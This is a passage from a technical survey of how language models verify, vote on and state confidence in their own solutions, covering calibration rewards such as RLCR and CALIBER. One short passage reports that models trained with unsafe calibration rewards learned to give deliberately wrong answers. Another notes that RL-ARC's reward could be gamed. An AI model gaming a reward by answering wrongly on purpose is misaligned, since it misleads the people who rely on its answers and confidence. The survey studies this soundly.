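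Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate, so they retrained the verifier's output layer to predict quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the loss weights overestimation nine times as heavily as underestimation, so the best prediction is one that the true success rate exceeds in about 90% of cases. Using these estimates to set the number of candidates reduced computation, mostly on easier problems, and kept accuracy about the same. The formula for that number assumes that a program can recognise a correct candidate, so accuracy may fall below the target coverage if it cannot.

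The generator can also change while the verifier stays the same, as in reinforcement learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with their own company's model, which has an added output layer. They asked it whether a response's final answer was correct, averaged its probability over both orders of the options, and applied Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling on 1,024 responses by four other models and then left it unchanged. They used the resulting probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-1.7B with a "softmax judge", which had the same 27-billion-parameter base model and fitting procedure but used next-token probabilities.

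On 25,600 responses from the generator during training, the new judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. Both judges were somewhat underconfident. They differed less in discrimination, with a pooled AUROC of 0.956 for the new judge and 0.943 for the softmax judge. When only one of eight responses to a problem was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

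Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better generator. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge and to 75.5% with the softmax judge. The 1.3-point gap between the judges is within the noise of single training runs. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on only the 1,758 problems that the original model solved at most three times in eight. The judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of responses were correct. It gave a probability above 0.5 to 65% of correct responses and 9–10% of wrong ones. At that base rate, these figures imply that only about 58% of the responses it accepted were correct. Its AUROC was still 0.89, so refitting the scaling on hard problems, as they recommend, might correct most of the miscalibration.

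### Voting and verification at equal cost

Most comparisons of verifiers with voting give both methods the same number of candidates, which ignores the cost of verification. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods the same amount of computation instead. They studied generative verifiers, which write out a check before each verdict. If the program samples $S$ solutions and writes $V$ checks of each, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

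$$C = S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

Majority voting uses no verifier checks ($V=0$). The trained verifiers wrote checks twice as long as the solutions, so generating a candidate and checking it 32 times takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions. Doing this for four candidates takes as much compute as a majority vote over 260 solutions.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much computation. The table gives the other results. The third column shows how much more computation verification needed to match voting's best result, and the last two columns show the reported gain over voting and the extra computation required for that gain.

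| Model, as generator and verifier | Benchmark | To match voting | Gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
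| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting was more accurate at small computation budgets in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B it levelled off at around 128 solutions, and verification became the better use of computation only after that. Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH, probably because the correct answer to a hard problem is more often in the minority. A prompted verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation as a trained one to reach the same accuracy. Some of the gains are very small, however. The tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, so a gain of 2.5% on GPQA is between one and two questions.

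These ratios don't apply to verifiers that only output a score. Such a verifier reads each solution once, which takes about as much computation as writing it if the two models are the same size. Scoring therefore doubles the computation instead of multiplying it by 65. Math-Shepherd's step verifiers beat a vote over the same 256 candidates by 1.6 to 8.3 points, and a vote over 512 candidates would probably have closed little of that gap. So a scoring verifier that suits the generator should overtake voting with much less computation than a generative verifier needs, although Singhi and colleagues did not test this.

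They also fitted a rule for dividing a budget $C$ between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so with ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

Iyengar replied that no fixed rule works everywhere, because the best division depends on the budget, the generator and the verifier's errors. Iyengar instead proposed labeling a small pilot set, typically with 8 to 64 solutions per problem, estimating the success and acceptance rates from it, and using the formula for verified success to choose a division. On new problems, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot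 requires known answers to problems like those the system will face, and none of these compute budgets include the work of labeling it.

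## Confidence taken from the model itself, and training for calibration

Training a verifier requires labelled solutions, and running it requires computation. The generator already produces signals of its confidence with little extra computation, so a separate verifier may be unnecessary if those signals can be used to distinguish correct candidates from wrong ones.

Researchers use "confidence" to mean either an output probability, which a program computes from the numbers the network assigns to possible next tokens, or a stated confidence, which the model writes in its response, such as "0.6". The two can differ. For example, a model may write "0.6" with a probability of 0.99. The 0.99 means that the model almost always states 60% confidence in that solution, not that the solution is 99% likely to be correct.

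### Scores from the whole token distribution

The solution probability uses one number per position, the probability of the token the model sampled. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. For a solution of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\frac{1}{V\,p_{ij}}\right]$$

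where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. A position contributes zero if all tokens are equally likely, and more as the probability becomes concentrated on a few of them.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and the model samples one with probability 0.7. If the other three have probability 0.1 each, the position contributes 0.43 to self-certainty. If they have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it contributes 1.32, because two of them are now very unlikely. The solution probability is the same in both cases. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the many improbable ones dominate the average, so self-certainty mainly measures how little probability the model gives to irrelevant continuations.

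The formula for self-certainty doesn't depend on which token the model sampled, so an unusual but harmless word doesn't lower the score directly. This removes part of the wording effect. But a mistake doesn't lower the score directly either, so self-certainty can reveal a mistake only if the model becomes less certain afterwards. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the model factored a quadratic equation wrongly, and self-certainty stayed low through later steps that followed correctly from the mistake. Length-normalised probability gave those steps about the same score as the steps of a correct solution.

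They also found that length-normalised probability favoured long responses and those that never reached an answer, often because the model had started to repeat itself. Self-certainty hardly changed with length and gave low scores to responses without an answer.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LiveBench-Math contains problems published after the model's release.

| Benchmark and number of candidates | First candidate with an answer | Highest self-certainty | Plain vote | Rank-weighted vote |
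|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, 32 | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K, 64 | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH, 64 | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |

Choosing solutions by self-certainty gained 7.6 points on MATH, so the score partly separates correct from wrong solutions to the same problem. But plain voting gained almost twice as much without using any score.

The last column combines voting with self-certainty. A candidate with rank $r$ by self-certainty gets $(N-r+1)^p$ votes, so $p=0$ is a plain vote and a very large $p$ is best-of-N. The combination raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 56.15% to 56.51%, with $p=1.2$ chosen after seeing the results. Self-certainty is more useful where voting isn't possible, for example when each candidate is a different computer program. On a programming benchmark, it beat greedy decoding with both models Kang and colleagues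 tested.

### The weakest stretch of a solution

An average over a whole solution can hide a short stretch in which the model was unsure. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore scored parts of solutions. Their confidence at position $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

where the sum covers only the $k$ most probable tokens. The minus sign can look like a mistake, but $C_i$ is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other $k-1$ tokens then have very negative logarithms. If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, $C_i$ would equal that position's self-certainty plus a constant.

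Their program averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the solution by its lowest window average. Qwen3-8B wrote about 18,000 tokens per solution on AIME 2025, so a window covers roughly a ninth of a solution, which is far too long to reveal a single wrong digit. Windows with low averages tend to contain repeated hesitation, with words such as "wait" and "think again".

Fu and colleagues sampled 512 solutions per problem from five open-weight reasoning models. They either weighted all the votes by confidence, or kept only the most confident 10% of solutions and then took the weighted vote. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 23 combinations of a model and a benchmark, which was either a mathematics competition or GPQA. An unweighted vote scored 83.0%.

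| Part of the solution scored | All solutions | Most confident 10% only |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Whole solution | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Weakest window | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Weighting by confidence changed almost nothing, as Wang and colleagues had found with length-normalised probability. Discarding solutions helped because it uses the order of the scores, even when they are close together. Scoring the whole solution achieved 0.9 points of the 1.4-point gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the weakest stretch.

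These gains are compatible with the near-zero correlations between probability and correctness within single questions. They come from different scores, and keeping only the highest-scoring solutions can raise the share of correct ones even when the score is only weakly related to correctness. Suppose 40% of the solutions to a problem are correct, all the others share one wrong answer, and the scores have normal distributions with a within-question AUROC of 0.6. Correct solutions then make up about 55% of the top-scoring tenth, so they win a vote they would otherwise lose. With an AUROC of 0.5, their share would stay at 40%.

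Fu and colleagues also plot scores to show that correct and wrong solutions score differently. The plot pools 30 problems, so part of the difference may come from some problems being harder than others. The results of discarding solutions are better evidence because the program compares only solutions to the same problem.

Results varied widely around the average. On the mathematics competitions, keeping only the 10% of solutions whose weakest window had the highest confidence beat plain voting in 12 of 20 cases, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. The losses came from problems on which the most confident solutions agreed on a wrong answer.

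The best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, up from 97.0% with a plain vote. This result used a rule that scores the last 2,048 tokens rather than the weakest window. On HMMT 2025, the same rule lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain on AIME is less than one problem.

Using the weakest window can also save computation, because a program can stop writing a solution as soon as any window's confidence falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete solutions to the same problem. Fu and colleagues report up to 84.7% fewer tokens than voting with 512 solutions, but their program also stops sampling once 95% of the weighted votes agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence solutions early saved about 30% of the tokens, and adding the agreement rule, which plain voting could also use, brought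 the saving to 67%.

### Letting the model judge its own solutions

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a way to make votes weighted by confidence more useful when the scores are nearly equal. If $c_i$ is the confidence in candidate $i$, its vote has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 differ by a factor of 1.06 when used directly as weights, but with $T = 0.05$ their weights differ by a factor of 2.7. Taubenfeld and colleagues fitted $T$ for each model and type of confidence on a tenth of the data, so the method needs a few labelled problems.

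A vote weighted by the model's confidence can match the accuracy of a plain vote with fewer candidates, and one comparison measured this reduction for four confidence signals. The largest reduction came from the model's probability of rating its solution "1" rather than "0", a form of P(True). With ten candidates, a vote weighted by this probability was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6 candidates, a reduction of 46%. The reduction was 31% for length-normalised probability, 30% for a stated rating from 0 to 100, and 10% for a stated rating of 0 or 1.

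Signals with better within-question discrimination gave larger savings, so the 0-or-1 rating was the worst for choosing even though it was the best calibrated. Length-normalised probability saved 24% even when used directly as a weight, without the softmax, so its scores carry a useful signal even though they are nearly equal.

With ten candidates, the best signal improved accuracy over plain voting by only 1.1% in relative terms, for example from 70.0% to 70.8%. But the signal takes little compute to obtain, because the program adds only about 20 tokens to each solution and reads one probability.

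To see what the model's confidence reflects, Taubenfeld and colleagues had two doctoral students read 90 solutions without knowing the confidence scores or the right answers. The researchers balanced the low-confidence solutions between cases where plain voting was right and cases where it was wrong. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence solutions and 33% of the high-confidence ones. The most telling signs were missing calculations and final answers that were not among the options.

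This method uses the generator as a verifier without training it to verify. The signal is the probability the model assigns to a judgement about the solution, rather than to the solution's text. Trained verifiers such as those in *Math-Shepherd* have achieved larger gains over voting, although with different models and more candidates.

### What hidden states reveal

A model's output probabilities may not show everything it has computed about a solution. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for every token, its hidden state, and the output layer turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities. To find out what else a hidden state $h$ contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on it. A linear probe estimates the probability that an answer is correct as

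$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h + b))}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled examples and the network stays fixed.

In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-7B as it solved true-or-false logic puzzles. The probes predicted the right answer better after each step the model wrote, so the model was extracting useful information from its own reasoning. Near the end of a solution, probes on the middle layers predicted the answer better than probes on later layers, which suggests that the later layers did not fully use this information.

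Xie and colleagues then measured confidence without training a probe. They applied the model's output layer to each intermediate layer's output and counted how many layers already gave the final answer. Layers agreed with the final answer less often in wrong solutions. Weighting votes by this agreement beat plain voting by a reported 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model. The test covered only true-or-false answers, and individual layers first had to be corrected for bias. For example, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "true" a probability above 90% on every puzzle.

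In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RLVR and compared several signals of whether its answers to mathematics problems were correct. The average probability of the tokens in the final answer had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, because the reasoning before it had usually settled the answer. A linear probe on the last layer reached 0.65, and a separate classifier, a fully trained copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model, reached 0.78. They also cite Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), who found that hidden states contain information about errors that the output does not reflect.

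This helps explain why a verifier that starts as a copy of the generator can work. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier computes its score by rescaling the logit of one reserved token. That logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so training only the reserved token's weights would have made the verifier a linear probe. They trained the whole network, which also lets it compute new features. The increase from 0.65 to 0.78 may be due to that extra training.

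However, these AUROCs are pooled across problems, so a probe may only be detecting which problems are hard, as Bulut's did after the first few tokens of a solution. A probe on complete solutions might do better. Even a successful probe shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves no room for doubt

RLVR gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that, on some group of problems the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model answers A with probability $a$, its average reward is

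$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

This is highest at $a=1$, so the best policy gives A an output probability of 1, although A is correct only 60% of the time. The loss in next-token training on the correct answers would instead be lowest at $a=0.6$, which is calibrated.

RLVR pushes output probabilities towards certainty, but it doesn't push stated confidence in any direction, because the reward doesn't depend on it. A right answer earns 1 whether the model states a confidence of 0.1 or 0.99. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this as a miscalibration penalty that is zero everywhere. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

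### Overconfidence after RLVR

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured both kinds of confidence in Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR. The table gives averages over MATH500 and four sets of competition problems. The overconfidence measure counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Confidence | Stage | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
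| Output probability | Before RLVR | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Output probability | After RLVR | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before RLVR | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After RLVR | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues' results on how RLVR affects calibration are mixed, although they conclude that it does harm. ECE improved for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose. Overconfidence increased for output probability and decreased for stated confidence. The clearest harm was to discrimination, which fell for both and left stated confidence nearly useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

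Some of the values Ma and colleagues report also don't fit their definitions. They define output probability as the product of all token probabilities, which would be close to zero for a long solution, yet they report that its average rose from 0.88 to over 0.98 during training. They must have normalised it for length or used only some of the tokens. Their overconfidence formula, as printed, can never exceed ECE, but several of their results do. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

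One explanation for the overconfidence relies on a proof that reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't require the model to produce only one.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues also derive a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, let $\varphi$ be the confidence in a solution, and let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that compares the average confidence $c$ with the model's accuracy. Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model helps it most. With a suitable measure of distance between models, the inner product of the two gradients is

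$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\varphi)$$

If the model is overconfident, the loss rises with $c$, so the derivative is positive. If correct solutions also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive. The inner product is then negative, so a step that improves one goal worsens the other. A model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer of its confident solutions, but those are the ones most often correct.

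The derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, and its conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, and the correct ones have a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8. If the model wrote only wrong solutions, its average confidence would fall from 0.85 to 0.80, but its accuracy would fall from 0.5 to 0. The gap between them would grow from 0.35 to 0.80, so calibration would get worse along with accuracy. Accuracy and calibration do not conflict in general, though they do for training methods that use a fixed target for confidence.

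Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by having the model state its confidence after the solution and rewarding the two parts separately. The reward for a right answer affects only the tokens of the solution, and the reward for calibration affects only the tokens of the stated confidence. The target for the stated confidence combines the solution's correctness with the success rate of eight solutions to the same problem. Their method, DCPO, had an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as ordinary RLVR's accuracy. Without the separation, ECE was 0.258 and accuracy was 57.3%.

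### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues instead added a Brier score to the reward. In their method, called RLCR, the model writes a solution, an analysis of its uncertainty and a stated confidence $q$. With $R$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R - (q - R)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

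$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best stated confidence for any answer is therefore $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every calibration reward has this second property. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Adding a reward for correctness to a logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. The average reward for an honest model is then

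$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost 0. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. A Brier penalty multiplied by $k$ is safe only if $k$ is at most 1. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards did learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose.

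Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The table shows results for stated confidence, except in the third row, where a separate classifier scores the RLVR model's answers. The other subjects are three sets of factual questions, plus CommonsenseQA and GPQA.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
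|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

RLCR matched the classifier's calibration in mathematics without needing a second model, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It matched the classifier at this only after a warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and the warm-up lowered its accuracy in other subjects by seven points. In those subjects, RLCR was slightly better than the classifier on both measures, though its ECE of 0.25 is still high.

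The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. For a model trained on questions that require combining several documents, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, or to 0.09 when the model skipped the analysis. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis reduced ECE only to 0.34.

### Successors in 2026

RLCR trains stated confidence against the correctness of one solution, whereas some later methods use the success rate over several solutions to the same problem. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence, and they have it do so both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so they train that estimate against the success rate. After reasoning, it can assess the solution it has written, so they train the second estimate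 against that solution's correctness.

They trained simplified versions of earlier methods in the same way for comparison. The results are for numerical mathematics problems. If a method states its confidence both before and after reasoning, the results use the confidence stated after. CoCA-lite states confidence only before reasoning.

| Method | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy (%) | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy (%) |
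|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6 | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9 | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7 |

On the 30-billion-parameter model, CoCA-lite was almost perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, much like a scorer that gives every solution the average success rate. CALIBER was clearly best on the smaller model, but on the larger one RLCR and DCPO-lite did about as well. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's training checkpoint using the same problems on which they report these results, so all these figures are somewhat too favourable. On GPQA and trivia questions, which were not used to choose checkpoints, CALIBER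 had the lowest ECE at both model sizes.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. The reward falls if the answer is right but the two numbers differ, or if the answer is wrong but confidence in the reasoning is high. For Qwen3-8B on commonsense, science and factual questions, including StrategyQA, ECE was 0.48 after RLVR, 0.22 after RLCR and 0.17 after RL-ARC. However, no part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is correct, so a model could score well by giving its confidence in the answer for both numbers.

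Their experiments also suggest that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues found. On mathematics, RLCR scored 0.6 points below RLVR with Qwen3-8B, but 7.4 points below it with a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. RL-ARC reduced the gap with the Llama model to 2.8 points.

### Choosing solutions by stated confidence

The AUROCs in these training studies compare answers to different problems, so they don't show whether stated confidence can be used to choose among candidate answers to one problem. Training a model to state its success rate on a problem doesn't teach it to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones, because all candidates for that problem have the same target.

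CALIBER's two confidence numbers give some indirect evidence of what a model learns from its own solution. The model states the first number before it writes anything, so the change from the first to the second reflects what the solution adds. On questions outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after right answers and lowered it by 3.6 points after wrong ones. The model therefore learned something from its solutions, but the adjustment was small.

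Damani and colleagues tested selection with an RLCR model on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and CommonsenseQA. Weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate on average than plain voting or weighting by length-normalised likelihood. Returning the candidate with the highest stated confidence was less accurate than the confidence-weighted vote. They did not test a vote weighted by their separate classifier, so the results do not show whether a model trained to state its confidence can replace a verifier.
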